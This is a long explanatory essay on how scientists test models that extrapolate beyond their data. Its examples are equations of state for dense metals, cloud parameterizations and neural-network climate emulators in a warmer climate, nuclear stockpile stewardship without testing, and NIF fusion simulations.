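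At very high temperature, the material becomes an ideal gas of nuclei and free electrons. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Equation of state and transport coefficients of warm dense aluminum*, found that at about 12 million K the pressures predicted by three different models of aluminium's electrons all approach that of an ideal gas with 13 free electrons per atom. The ideal-gas limit is less accurate for internal energy, which is still about 20% above the ideal-gas value because removing the electrons took energy.

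Between these limits, physicists rely on two kinds of simulation that start from quantum mechanics:

- Density-functional molecular dynamics calculates the state of the electrons for one arrangement of the nuclei, moves the nuclei a tiny step under the resulting forces, and repeats. Heat spreads the electrons over more and more states, and by about 1 million K the standard method is impractical.
- Path-integral Monte Carlo represents each particle as a closed path and averages over a random sample of paths. The paths get shorter as the temperature rises, so this method works best where the other becomes too expensive.

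The two methods use different approximations, so comparing them where both are practical is a useful test. For boron at 505,000 K, Zhang and colleagues found that the pressures from the two methods differ by less than 5%. Militzer and colleagues combined nearly 5,000 such simulations of 21 materials and report pressure differences of 2% or less. Their helium results also converge to the standard theory of a thin plasma at the hot end. That theory provides an independent check on the hot side of the table's middle range, but comparing the two methods tests each only near the temperature where one takes over from the other.

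### Whether the right form carries accuracy beyond the data

Chisolm and colleagues argue that building an equation of state this way justifies extrapolating from it. If the construction captures the correct physics, the equation has the right functional form, even if some of its parameters are uncertain. A good match to data in one region, such as along the Hugoniot, is then a reason to expect roughly equal accuracy where there are no data. If a flexible curve matched the same points, there would be no such reason to trust it elsewhere.

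They tested the idea on aluminium. Most of their inputs came from density-functional calculations, with a small correction to match measurements at low pressure. They left out vibrations too large to model with simple springs and interactions between the vibrations and excited electrons, both of which are hard to calculate. For 27 solid elements at low pressure, this simplified free energy gives the thermal energy and entropy to within 5%.

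The predicted Hugoniot of aluminium agrees with experiment up to about 40 GPa. From 40 to 125 GPa it falls below the experimental error bars by at most about 1%, probably because the calculation omits the solid's strength. It agrees again throughout the liquid, up to about 500 GPa. The predicted range for melting under shock is 126 to 156 GPa, and the measured range is 125 to 150 GPa. At about 1,000 GPa, the measurements fall noticeably below the prediction.

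This failure lies outside the range they had set for the equation of state, which was a density of at most 6.15 g/cc and a temperature of at most five times the melting point. They set these limits by asking how far they could trust each ingredient. For example, the melting curve had independent support only up to 200 GPa, but they decided to accept it up to 400 GPa.

Chisolm and colleagues think a change of crystal structure is the most likely cause. Their free energy describes aluminium with its atoms in the arrangement they have at room pressure. Calculations for absolute zero predict a switch to a different arrangement at 5.93 g/cc, which can't be detected from the first arrangement's free energy alone. The switch could matter even though shocked aluminium melts before reaching that density, because they obtained the liquid's free energy by matching it to the solid's along the melting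 curve. At high pressure, they may have matched the liquid to a solid with the wrong crystal structure.

Ionization weakens the argument further. Up to the melting point, excited electrons contribute at most 5% of aluminium's energy, entropy and pressure, so the Hugoniot in that range hardly tests the electronic part of the free energy. Above about 100,000 K, that part dominates. Li and colleagues kept the cold and ionic parts of an aluminium table fixed and calculated the Hugoniot with three different electronic parts. One came from their own density-functional calculation, which randomly samples the sparsely occupied electron states to stay practical at high temperature. The other two came from the Thomas–Fermi–Dirac model and an ionization-equilibrium model.

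| Density on the Hugoniot (g/cc) | Thomas–Fermi–Dirac pressure | Ionization-equilibrium pressure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 2% higher | 3% higher |
| 10 | 26% higher | 12% lower |
| 12 | 120% higher | 31% lower |

The percentages compare each model with the density-functional result, which is 1,488 GPa at 8 g/cc and 3,470 GPa at 10 g/cc. Most of the measurements lie below 9 g/cc, where they agree with all three models. Like the engineer's tests on nitrogen, they therefore cannot distinguish between the models.

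Here too, how closely the models agree depends on the quantity compared. The three models' highest compressions range only from 4.79 to 5.28, but their pressures at 12 g/cc differ by up to a factor of three. Near the maximum compression, pressure rises steeply while density barely changes, so a modest error in density corresponds to a very large one in pressure. The 26% error at 10 g/cc also supports Chisolm and colleagues' doubts about Thomas–Fermi–Dirac, since the pressure there is more than three times the conventional threshold. This support is limited, however, because the error is measured against another calculation and the shocked metal is hot as well as dense.

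The argument still supports a narrower claim, close to the rule about the local range. With the right form, a physicist knows how to combine the cold, ionic and electronic parts, but each part contains whole functions of density and temperature that someone has to establish in the conditions where they will be used. A match along one curve can also hide errors that cancel there but not elsewhere.

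### Tables that disagree

Gold is a common reference material in high-pressure work, so errors in its equation-of-state table can spread to measurements of other materials. *An Uncertainty-Aware Equation of State for Gold* (Yang and Gaffney, 2025) presents a new table, U790, and compares it with two older ones from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Of the older tables, L790 uses the Thomas–Fermi model for the hot electrons, and Y790 uses a quantum model of an average atom. U790 extends to 100 g/cc, about five times gold's normal density, and to more than 3 million K.

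All three tables are consistent with the measured Hugoniot. Away from it, U790 and the older tables generally agree to within about 10% over much of their shared range, but differ considerably more in some regions. These larger differences vary systematically with density and temperature. Yang and Gaffney take this as a sign that the models represent the physics differently, especially the physics of hot electrons, and not just that their parameters are slightly off.

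U790 also includes an uncertainty for each value. Yang and Gaffney assigned relative errors of 5.1% to the cold part of the free energy, 1.4% to the electronic part, 3.6% to the part from simple vibrations and 4% to the correction to those vibrations. They then fitted each part with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives a wider error band where there are fewer data points, and calculated the resulting uncertainty in the pressure.

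These bands depend on the error percentages used as inputs. The 5% for the cold part comes mainly from comparing calculated pressures with measurements, up to 36 g/cc, on gold squeezed between diamonds. Yang and Gaffney call this conservative, although the largest difference they found was about 8%, and they apply the 5% figure up to 100 g/cc. They acknowledge that the true errors are probably not uniform and may be correlated between neighbouring points. A user can therefore learn more about errors in the form of the model by comparing U790 with Y790 than by looking at the band around either.

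The boron experiment shows how hard it is to settle such differences with a single measurement. Boron's Hugoniot had previously been measured only up to 400 GPa, and the experiment added a point at 5,608 GPa, fourteen times that pressure. This point lies almost exactly on the curve from Zhang and colleagues' simulations and on that of LEOS 50, an older Livermore table based on Thomas–Fermi theory. Two other tables also fit within the error in density. The simulations and the Thomas–Fermi tables disagree most clearly at the maximum compression, which occurs at about 85,000 GPa, fifteen times the measured pressure. There the simulations give a compression of 4.6, and the tables are 5.5 to 6.9% stiffer.

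Zhang and colleagues also checked how much these errors would matter for one use of the table, a thin boron shell that a laser implodes to make fusion neutrons. Their simulated pressures differed from LEOS 50 by up to about 20%, so they reran a one-dimensional model of the implosion with all the LEOS 50 pressures multiplied by 0.8, and again with them multiplied by 1.2. The number of neutrons fell by 35% with the lower pressures and rose by 48% with the higher ones.

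## Representing unresolved processes in a warmer climate

Like the simulations that use equation-of-state tables, a climate model solves conservation laws that contain fitted relations. It divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates how much air, water, momentum and energy pass between them. The boxes are typically 50 to 100 km wide (Rasp, Pritchard and Gentine, 2018, *Deep learning to represent sub-grid processes in climate models*), but a cloud may be only a few hundred metres across. The model represents processes smaller than a box with parameterizations, which are closures based on the quantities it calculates for each box. Modellers check their parameterizations mainly against the present climate and then use them to predict a warmer one.

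### The energy balance after a doubling of carbon dioxide

Earth gains energy from sunlight and loses it by reflecting light and emitting infrared radiation. Let N be the energy gained minus the energy lost, in watts per square metre. Extra carbon dioxide reduces the infrared that escapes, which raises N by an amount F, called the forcing. The planet then warms, and its gains and losses change again. For a modest warming ΔT,

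N = F + λΔT,

where λ is the change in N per kelvin and is negative. Because energy is conserved, the planet keeps gaining heat until N is zero, so it eventually warms by −F/λ.

Energy conservation gives this equation but not the values of F and λ. For a doubling of carbon dioxide, F is 3.93 watts per square metre, according to *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*, a chapter of the 2021 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments.

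The simplest part of λ is the Planck response, the extra infrared a planet emits per kelvin of warming if nothing else changes. Earth emits about 240 watts per square metre, as a blackbody would at 255 K. Because emission rises as the fourth power of temperature, one more kelvin adds about 4 × 240/255, or 3.8 watts per square metre. Calculations with a realistic atmosphere give 3.22. Dividing the forcing from doubled CO2, 3.93 watts per square metre, by 3.22 gives a warming of 1.2 K.

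Other changes, called feedbacks, add to λ. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas. Melting ice exposes darker ground and sea. The table shows the IPCC's assessed values with their 90% ranges. The last column gives the warming at each end of that row's range, with the other rows held at their central values.

| Process | Contribution to λ (W/m² per K) | Range | Warming (K) |
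| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planck response | −3.22 | −3.4 to −3.0 | 2.9–4.2 |
| Water vapour and vertical temperature profile | 1.30 | 1.1 to 1.5 | 2.9–4.1 |
| Ice and snow | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 | 2.8–4.3 |
| Clouds | 0.42 | −0.10 to 0.94 | 2.3–6.1 |
| Vegetation, chemistry and other processes | −0.01 | −0.27 to 0.25 | 2.8–4.4 |

The central values add up to −1.16, which gives a warming of 3.4 K. The IPCC's best estimate is lower, at 3 K with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 K, because it also uses evidence from past climates and observed warming. Clouds contribute most of the spread. The warming is especially uncertain at the high end because λ is in the denominator, so equal increases in the cloud feedback add more and more warming as λ approaches zero.

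### How the heat budget limits rainfall

The amount of water vapour that air can hold rises by a fraction L/(R_v T²) per kelvin, where L is the heat needed to evaporate a kilogram of water and R_v is the gas constant for water vapour. At 280 K this is about 7%. Relative humidity, the vapour present as a fraction of the maximum, changes little as the climate warms, so the total vapour in the atmosphere also rises by about 7% per kelvin, though rainfall need not rise at the same rate.

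Isaac Held and Brian Soden explained in *Robust Responses of the Hydrological Cycle to Global Warming* (2006) why global rainfall does not rise by 7% per kelvin of warming. Water vapour releases heat when it condenses into rain. The atmosphere stores very little of this heat over a year, so it has to radiate the heat away. The world gets about a metre of rain a year, which releases about 80 watts per square metre. If rainfall rose by 7% per kelvin, the atmosphere would have to radiate an extra 5.6 watts per square metre for each kelvin. In climate models, the atmosphere's radiative cooling rises much more slowly, and global rainfall rises by only about 2% per kelvin.

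The heat budget also constrains the circulation. If each kilogram of rising air carries 7% more vapour but total rainfall grows by 2%, the air must on average rise about 5% more slowly. Modellers can infer this without knowing the details of individual clouds.

They still need a constitutive relation for how air absorbs and emits infrared, but laboratories can measure it for each gas. The limit applies only to the global average. A single storm can draw in vapour from a wide area, and the air around it can radiate away the heat it releases over the following days, so the heaviest downpours can intensify by much more than 2% per kelvin.

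### What convection and cloud schemes do

A convection scheme starts with the temperature and humidity at each height in one column of the grid. It calculates whether air lifted from near the surface would be warmer, and therefore lighter, than its surroundings. If so, the scheme simulates a rising plume, which mixes with the air around it at an assumed rate and condenses water as it cools. The main model then receives the calculated rainfall and the heating and drying at each height. The scheme must conserve water and energy, but these conservation laws do not determine the mixing rate.

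A cloud scheme estimates how much of each box is cloudy. One classic formula is

C = 1 − √((1 − H)/(1 − H_c)),

where C is the cloudy fraction, H the average relative humidity of the box and H_c the humidity at which cloud starts to form. If H is 0.9, the cloudy fraction is 29% when H_c is 0.8 and 42% when H_c is 0.7. Nobody can measure H_c directly, since it stands for all the variation in humidity within a box. Modellers tune it, for example by adjusting it until the model reflects as much sunlight as satellites observe.

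Suppose one modeller tunes H_c to 0.8 and keeps it fixed, while another uses a scheme in which H_c is 0.8 today but rises by 0.005 for each kelvin of warming. Both schemes predict 29% cloud cover in the present climate. After 4 K of warming at the same relative humidity, the first still predicts 29% but the second predicts 25%. If cloud reflects 100 watts per square metre more sunlight than the sea beneath it, the reflected sunlight in the two schemes differs by 3.8 watts per square metre wherever such clouds occur. Tuning to the present average could not have revealed this difference, which is about as large as the forcing from doubling carbon dioxide.

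Comparing warm and cold regions in present-day data is an imperfect way to estimate the effect of temperature, because the regions also differ in their winds, sunlight and vertical temperature profile, and global warming will not change all of these in the same proportions.

### Evidence from past and observed warming

Evidence from other climates can test the combined effect of all the feedbacks without relying on a cloud scheme. Between the late nineteenth century and 2006–2019, the world warmed by about 1.03 K. The IPCC estimates that the forcing rose by about 2.2 watts per square metre and that the planet was still gaining heat at 0.6 watts per square metre. The energy balance gives λ = −(2.2 − 0.6)/1.03, or about −1.55, which implies that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by 2.5 K.

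This estimate has two weaknesses. The first is that pollution particles reflect an uncertain amount of sunlight, so the forcing could have been anywhere from about 1.5 to 2.9, and the implied warming from 1.7 to 4.3 K. The second is that λ depends on where the ocean warms. In recent decades the western tropical Pacific warmed more than the eastern part, which favours low, reflective clouds over the cooler water in the east. If the east catches up, some of these clouds may disappear, and the warming would then be larger than the record implies.

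At the height of the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, the world was 5 to 7 K colder than before industrialization, and the carbon dioxide concentration was about 190 parts per million instead of 280. This difference is 0.56 of a halving, so at 3 K per doubling it explains only 1.7 K of the cooling. Ice sheets, dust and other gases bring the total forcing to very roughly −8 watts per square metre. With 6 K of cooling, this implies about 2.9 K per doubling. At 6 K per doubling, the same forcing would have cooled the world by about 12 K. This evidence is therefore more useful for ruling out very high values than for choosing between 2.5 and 3.5 K, since the forcing is uncertain and clouds may respond differently in a cold world with large ice sheets.

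### Neural networks trained in one climate

Finer simulations can calculate large convective clouds directly but need too much computing to run for a century. Rasp and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to imitate them. In the model that generated the training data, each box of a coarse global grid contained its own small cloud simulation, eight columns wide with 4 km per column. The simulated planet was covered by ocean with fixed surface temperatures. The network had about half a million parameters and was trained on 140 million examples from one simulated year. It predicted the heating, moistening, radiation and rain in each column of the coarse grid from conditions such as the temperature and humidity at each height.

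They then replaced the global model's cloud simulations and radiation scheme with the network and simulated five years. The model stayed stable and closely reproduced the average climate and the heaviest rainfall. The network was about 20 times faster than the parts it replaced. It nearly conserved energy, although its training did not require this.

The network also worked when Rasp and colleagues added a pattern of warmer and cooler water, which made some places up to 3 K warmer than before. But when they warmed the whole ocean by 4 K, the tropical rain belt blurred and the temperatures were badly wrong. In the original climate, a network trained only on the warmer climate worked at the equator but failed at the poles, where the air was colder than anything in its training data.

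A third network, trained on half a year of data from each climate, worked in both and at the temperatures between them. *Stable machine-learning parameterization of subgrid processes for climate modeling* (2020) likewise concludes that simulating a warming climate also requires training data from a warm climate. Obtaining that data is practical because a short fine-scale simulation provides enough. However, the warm data come from a simulation, and nobody can check them against observations of that climate.

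### What exact conservation did for the warm climate

Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues (2019), in *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems*, built conservation into a similar network by requiring it to balance energy, water, and infrared and solar radiation in every column. The network predicts all but four of its outputs freely, and fixed final layers calculate the other four from the balances. They trained the network with these layers in place.

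In the training climate, the network conserved all four quantities to about one part in 100 billion, and its mean squared error was within 3% of an unconstrained network's. The four calculated outputs had systematically larger errors, probably because the errors in all the other outputs carry over into them. The constraint made the total heating and moistening of each column more accurate, but not their individual parts. Exact conservation is still worthwhile in long simulations, where a parameterization that creates energy can add more heat than the greenhouse gases do.

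Enforcing conservation laws did not fix the networks' errors in a warmer climate. *Towards Physically-consistent, Data-driven Models of Convection* (Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues, 2020) tested three networks in the tropics of a world 4 K warmer. One was unconstrained, one was penalized during training for violating the conservation laws, and one satisfied them exactly. All three made extremely large errors, such as overestimating the moistening by convection fivefold.

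Four balances barely constrain a network's more than 200 outputs. The network can put far too much moisture into one layer of air and remove the same excess from another without changing the total. Similarly, the engineer could not tell from conservation of energy which equation of state for nitrogen was right.

### Rescaling the inputs

Beucler and colleagues had more success when they changed the network's inputs, replacing specific humidity (the mass of water vapour per kilogram of air) with relative humidity. Near the surface, air at 27 °C and 80% relative humidity contains about 18 grams of vapour per kilogram. At 31 °C and the same relative humidity, it contains about 23. A network trained only on values up to 20 grams has to extrapolate to the warmer air, but one that uses relative humidity receives 80% in both cases.

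Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021), in *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, rescaled three inputs in this way. They replaced specific humidity with relative humidity, and temperature with the buoyancy of a plume rising from near the surface. They also divided out the effect of temperature on evaporation. They trained models on an ocean-covered planet 4 K colder than the reference climate, then tested them on one 4 K warmer than the reference and on a cold planet with continents. The table shows the root-mean-square errors in watts per square metre.

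| Model trained on the cold ocean planet | Cold ocean planet | Warm ocean planet | Cold planet with continents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear regression, raw inputs | 17.0 | 27.5 | 15.6 |
| Linear regression, rescaled inputs | 17.2 | 25.9 | 15.7 |
| Neural network, raw inputs | 13.1 | 46.6 | 33.1 |
| Neural network, rescaled inputs | 13.0 | 20.5 | 17.2 |

With raw inputs, the network is more accurate than linear regression in the climate it was trained on but much less accurate in the warm one. Rescaling the inputs cuts its warm-climate error by more than half, to within 8% of the 19.0 error of a raw-input network trained on the warm planet. But on the planet with continents, the rescaled network is still slightly less accurate than linear regression. Adding a normalization step and dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, reduces its error there to 15.0.

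Like the bridge, the warmer climate is new as a whole, but rescaling keeps the local inputs within the training range. Beucler and colleagues report that two other groups' networks, one for ocean currents and one for classifying thunderstorms, transferred to warmer climates without rescaling. They suggest this may be because those networks relied heavily on velocities and their gradients, which changed little with warming.

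A network can still fail on familiar inputs if their relation to the outputs changes. If a column in a warmer climate has the same relative humidity and buoyancy as one in the original climate but clouds heat it differently, a network using these rescaled inputs will predict the same heating for both. Beucler and colleagues had physical reasons for their rescalings and selected among them using only the step from the cold climate to the reference one, so the warmest climate was a fair test. However, they tested each prediction separately and did not run the network inside a climate model, where small errors can build up.

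In *CERA*, Liu and O'Gorman (2025) tried to find suitable inputs automatically by training a network to convert atmospheric columns from the present climate and one 4 K warmer into internal values with similar distributions. Training used the warmer climate's temperatures and humidities but not the heating or rain they produce. The tests were run on a simulated planet with no land, and accuracy was measured by R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than the average. Between the present and the warmer climate, R² fell from 0.72 to 0.26 with raw inputs, from 0.72 to 0.46 with relative humidity and buoyancy, and from 0.75 to 0.53 with CERA. Even CERA left nearly half the variation in the warmer climate unexplained.

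### Learned models of the whole atmosphere

Some researchers now replace the entire atmosphere model, including the parts based on conservation laws, with a neural network. In *ACE2*, Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues (2024) trained such a network to predict the atmosphere six hours ahead from its present state, the sea surface temperature and carbon dioxide. It exactly conserves the mass of dry air and moisture, and it accurately reproduces global temperature trends over the past 80 years. But its responses are not entirely realistic when researchers change sea temperature or carbon dioxide separately. In one version, the land cooled when they warmed the sea.

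Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) blame the training data, in which sea temperature and carbon dioxide rise together (*Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*). Suppose land temperature changes by *a*·*s* + *b*·*c*, where *s* is the sea warming and *c* is the rise in carbon dioxide. If *c* always equals *k*·*s* in the training data, the change is (*a* + *b*·*k*)·*s*, so the data determine *a* + *b*·*k* but not *a* or *b* separately. A network can therefore fit the data perfectly with a negative value of *a*. When only the sea warms, the change is *a*·*s*, and that network would wrongly predict that the land cools if the true *a* is positive.

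Clark and colleagues therefore ran new physics-based simulations in which sea temperature and carbon dioxide varied independently. The sea warmed by 1 K a year for five years, while the carbon dioxide concentration jumped every 30 days to a random level between a quarter and four times a central value. An emulator trained partly on these runs accurately reproduced the physics-based model when the sea was 4 K warmer and when carbon dioxide suddenly quadrupled. It needed about 25% fewer training samples than either of two earlier versions. They also added an energy-conservation constraint, but report that the new simulations were necessary for separating the two effects. Because the emulator was trained on the physics-based model's output, it also reproduces that model's biases, including any errors in how clouds respond to warming.

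Training on observations avoids those biases but provides no warm climate to learn from. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight learned models trained on a reconstruction of the weather from 1979 to 2014. Some were hybrids that kept a conventional solver for the large-scale flow. All received historical sea temperatures and sea ice but not carbon dioxide, because a network can use its steady rise to tell the date and memorize when particular events happened. The models simulated the historical climate about as well as a conventional model, although some underestimated the warming trend. Their predictions diverged when the sea was 2 or 4 K warmer.

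*Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (2026) examines ACE2, one of the models with a trend problem. One version reproduced the historical warming when given carbon dioxide levels as an input, but a modified version without that input failed to learn the trend properly from sea temperatures. The first version therefore seems to have relied more on the steady rise in carbon dioxide than on how the atmosphere responds to a warmer sea. Hiding some inputs during training and removing their global averages improved results on unfamiliar climates.

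Nobody has measurements of a world with seas uniformly 4 K warmer, so Henn and colleagues could judge whether those runs were plausible only by comparing them with physics-based models. Past climates can also be used to test learned models outside their training data, and *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) applies this idea to ocean models.

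## Testing a whole prediction before relying on it

Like climate scientists, people who assess nuclear weapons without exploding them must judge their predictions by testing other quantities in other conditions. Oliver and colleagues set out a procedure for deciding whether those tests are good enough.

### Putting the error where it arises

When a model disagrees with data, modellers commonly add a correction to its output, as the engineer might have done with her nitrogen volumes. Oliver and colleagues add it inside the doubtful relation instead:

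τ ≈ τ_m(u; θ) + ε_m(u; α).

Here τ_m is again the fitted relation, and ε_m is a random term for its possible error. The numbers α describe properties of the random term, such as its spread. The trusted laws then determine how the error affects the quantity of interest. The procedure has three steps.

1. **Calibrate.** Start with a plausible range for each of the numbers θ and α, and narrow the ranges using data.
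2. **Check that all the data are plausible.** For each measurement, calculate how probable the model makes a result at least as unlikely as the one observed. If this falls below a chosen threshold, such as 5% or 1%, reject the model. The check includes the calibration data, because calibration only makes the fit as good as the model allows, which may not be very good.
3. **Assess the prediction.** Ask whether the quantity of interest depends on anything that the data did not test, and whether each relation stays within its local range.

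A model that passes the second step can still make a wrong prediction, because the prediction may depend strongly on a number that none of the measurements were sensitive to. This is not a problem if the number is known accurately, like the speed of light, but if it is the rate of a poorly understood chemical reaction, the prediction rests on a guess, however well everything else fits.

Oliver and colleagues arrange the tests in a pyramid. The bottom has many cheap experiments that each involve one relation, and the top has a few expensive ones on systems like the one of interest. The simple experiments are best for calibration, but a relation may depend on something absent from all of them. Only the complex experiments can reveal this dependence, and only if they measure something sensitive to the relation.

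### A spring, a damper and a missing cause

Their worked example is a mass on a spring, slowed by a damper (a device that resists motion by forcing a fluid through a gap). The trusted law is Newton's second law. The two fitted relations make the spring's force proportional to the displacement x and the damper's force proportional to the velocity, which gives

m d²x/dt² + c dx/dt + kx = 0,

where m is the mass, k the stiffness of the spring and c the strength of the damping. The quantity of interest is the peak speed of a mass of 5 units released from x = 4. The modeller has positions for masses of 1 and 2, recorded once per unit of time, with a typical measurement error of 0.01.

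Oliver and colleagues generated these data from a hidden system in which the damper's fluid warms as it moves and then resists less. They considered three modellers who knew different amounts about this.

The first modeller trusts both relations and only needs values for k and c. Calibrating on mass 1 gives k ≈ 2.95, close to the true value of 3, and c ≈ 0.8. But the model fails on its own calibration data, because it gives several of the measured positions a probability of about one in a million or less. The misses are small compared with the starting displacement of 4, but they are about five times the measurement error or more. A calculation from the published equations shows that this model would have overestimated the peak speed at mass 5 by only about 1%. Someone with only the data could not have known the error would be so small.

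The second modeller suspects the damper but does not know what is wrong with it. She could let c vary at random by enough to cover the model's errors. But she cannot tell whether c would vary more or less at mass 5, so Oliver and colleagues conclude that she cannot extrapolate with confidence, however good the fit.

The third modeller notices that the damper gets warm. A heavier mass loses energy more slowly, so the fluid should warm less and c should vary less. If so, using the variation found at mass 1 to predict for mass 5 will give a wider range than necessary. The modeller tests this by calibrating again on mass 2, and the standard deviation of c falls from about 0.041 to 0.023, as expected. All the positions for mass 2 are also plausible under the model calibrated on mass 1. Oliver and colleagues accept the prediction, and the true peak speed lies within the predicted range.

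The second and third modellers can use the same equations and the same random variation in c. The third is justified in predicting because her explanation implies how the error changes with mass, and she has tested that implication.

The example also shows why the local range is useful. By the same equations, the peak speed falls from about 5 at mass 1 to about 2.6 at mass 5. Mass 5 is outside the tested range, but the damper never moves faster than it did in the tests. Two masses are still weak evidence for a trend. If the damper had a seal that sticks at very low speeds, large masses could produce an effect that appears in neither data set.

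### Assessing weapons without exploding them

The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests and stopped in 1992. *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* (Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl, 2016) describes the programme that replaced testing. Reis helped to design the programme as a senior official. Its evidence forms a pyramid much like that of Oliver and colleagues. At the base, laboratories measure the properties of individual materials, including equations of state. Larger experiments combine several processes but stop short of a nuclear explosion. The archived results of the old tests are at the top. Computer codes connect this evidence to the quantity of interest, which is how a weapon would perform today.

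The laboratories summarize their assessments with a ratio of margin to uncertainty. The margin, M, is the gap between the expected value of a performance measure and the value at which the system would fail. The uncertainty, U, covers possible errors in both values. A ratio well above 1 means that the known errors are unlikely to exceed the margin.

Suppose the steel in the earlier bridge becomes unsafe at a strain of 0.10%. Its designer calculated a maximum strain of 0.06%, so M is 0.04. If each figure could be wrong by 0.01, adding the two errors gives U = 0.02 and a ratio of 2. If the errors are independent, she could instead take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives U = 0.014 and a ratio of 2.8. The ratio therefore means little unless people know how she combined the errors. It also covers only the errors somebody has thought of, so it would be no lower if she had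 overlooked the way wind can twist the deck.

A US National Academies review of the weapons laboratories suggests that such errors matter in practice. In one code, laboratory staff had varied the parameters within a model, the choice of model (such as which equation of state to use) and the numerical methods. All three affected the results significantly, but the parameters had the smallest effect. Early work on quantifying uncertainty had concentrated on parameters, and a value of U calculated mainly from them would be too small.

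According to the same review, results became less accurate when staff replaced an older equation of state with a more modern one. This led them to re-examine the equation, which the reviewers considered a good example of science correcting itself. More generally, if people have tuned one part of a code to compensate for errors in another, correcting either part alone can make the output worse.

### The charge that the basis is eroding

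John Hopkins and David Sharp argued in *The Scientific Foundation for Assessing the Nuclear Performance of Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2019) that this evidence is becoming weaker. Almost all the archived tests used newly made weapons, but the weapons in today's stockpile have aged, and some have refurbished or altered parts. If age affects performance in a way that the codes leave out, the archived tests cannot reveal it.

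Hopkins and Sharp also reject the claim that small changes must have small effects. Designers optimized weapons heavily to meet tight limits on size and weight, and small defects can seriously impair such designs. During the testing era, simulations generally disagreed significantly with the tests until someone adjusted the simulations. Hopkins and Sharp accept that a fully predictive code may be possible, but they argue that only a record of correct predictions could prove that one exists, and nobody can build that record without nuclear tests. They think the standard has slipped from direct evidence that a weapon works to "absence of evidence of unacceptable performance".

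Supporters of the programme reply that in 25 years no problem has needed a nuclear test to resolve it. Hopkins and Sharp answer that some serious problems in the past were found only because of a test. Inspectors can find a change in an old weapon, but they still need a simulation to work out what the change does.

The laboratories are more confident. In *One byte at a time* (Gibson, 2025), a Los Alamos publication, the head of weapons physics, Charlie Nakhleh, claims that a simulation matching the historical tests deserves very high confidence. Bob Webster, the laboratory's deputy director for weapons, instead cites his staff's practice of validating individual models in current experiments and then combining them in the codes to work out what follows. Webster's argument is stronger because it relies on the structure of a composite model. Matching old tests is weaker evidence when people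 have used those tests to adjust the code, and it provides little information about the effects of age.

Research on plutonium answers part of the charge more directly. Plutonium produces helium as it decays, and many experts expected the helium bubbles to merge into voids that would weaken the metal fairly quickly. Reis and colleagues describe how researchers examined old plutonium and made some that aged faster by adding a form that decays more quickly. The researchers found bubbles but no such voids, and other properties changed smoothly. In 2006 the laboratories estimated that most of the plutonium components would last at least 85 years. Like the third modeller, the researchers had a specific cause in mind and tested what it implied. But Reis and colleagues acknowledge that data on aged plutonium remained incomplete for the extreme conditions it meets in use, so part of its local range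 was untested.

The National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023) largely agrees with the critics about the codes. It finds that the codes used to design the current stockpile still rely heavily on calibration with underground tests, are not predictive outside the range of those data, and may be invalid if a weapon's design, manufacture or age changes. As a remedy, however, it proposes more detailed simulation together with focused experiments.

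Unlike these measures, a new nuclear test could reveal an important process that nobody has included. But each test covers one weapon in one condition, and Hopkins and Sharp themselves point out that scientists always had to use judgement to extend test results to other conditions. The laboratories' case is therefore good for weapons that remain close to a tested state and weakens as changes accumulate. Outsiders cannot easily judge how quickly it weakens, because many of the relevant figures are secret.

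### A public test of the codes

Fusion experiments at the National Ignition Facility provide a public test of similar codes. The facility's 192 laser beams heat the inside of a small metal cylinder, filling it with X-rays. The X-rays make a capsule the size of a small pellet implode, and the hydrogen inside fuses if it gets hot and dense enough. Ignition means fusion releases more energy than the laser delivered.

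The first ignition campaign ended in 2012 without achieving ignition. That July, *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (Crandall, 2012) summarized the campaign's progress for the US Department of Energy. The best codes had predicted that the capsules would ignite, or at least that fusion would heat the fuel substantially. On a scale where 1 corresponds to releasing a megajoule (MJ) of fusion energy, the experiments had reached 0.1. Capsule material had begun to contaminate the fuel at implosion speeds above 300 km/s, but the goal was 370 km/s.

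The team had to apply a time-varying correction of up to 60% to the calculated X-rays to match the observed motion of the capsules. Like the second modeller, they knew about the misfit but not its cause. Just before the review, a better equation of state for the capsule's shell reduced the correction to about 20%, so the old equation had caused part of the error. The corrected codes still did not reliably predict the energy released. Physics Today's *NIF ignition milestone remains elusive with 10 months to go* cites Steven Koonin, a former Department of Energy official who had reviewed the campaign. He noted that even after such adjustments, the best experiments produced only 20% of the predicted yield.

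Much of the remaining gap came from processes that the original simulations had left out or underestimated. For example, a plastic membrane about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre thick held each capsule in place, and it disturbed the implosion far more than anyone had expected. Osolin (2015), in *New NIF Implosion Models Reduce Discrepancies*, reports that including newly identified effects significantly narrowed the gap. Slides by Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion*, reproduce a later analysis of one experiment from March 2012:

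| Effects included in the simulation | Neutrons produced (× 10¹⁴) |
| --- | --- |
| None (perfectly symmetrical capsule) | 330 |
| Uneven X-rays only | 39 |
| Support membrane only | 22 |
| All known effects, in two dimensions | 11 |
| All known effects, in three dimensions | 6.0 |
| *Measured in the experiment* | *4.2* |

The membrane alone cuts the yield by a factor of 15, and all the effects together cut it by a factor of about 50. Adjusting the parameters of the symmetrical model would not have revealed the membrane. The final agreement is less impressive than it looks because the researchers already knew the experimental result when they did these calculations.

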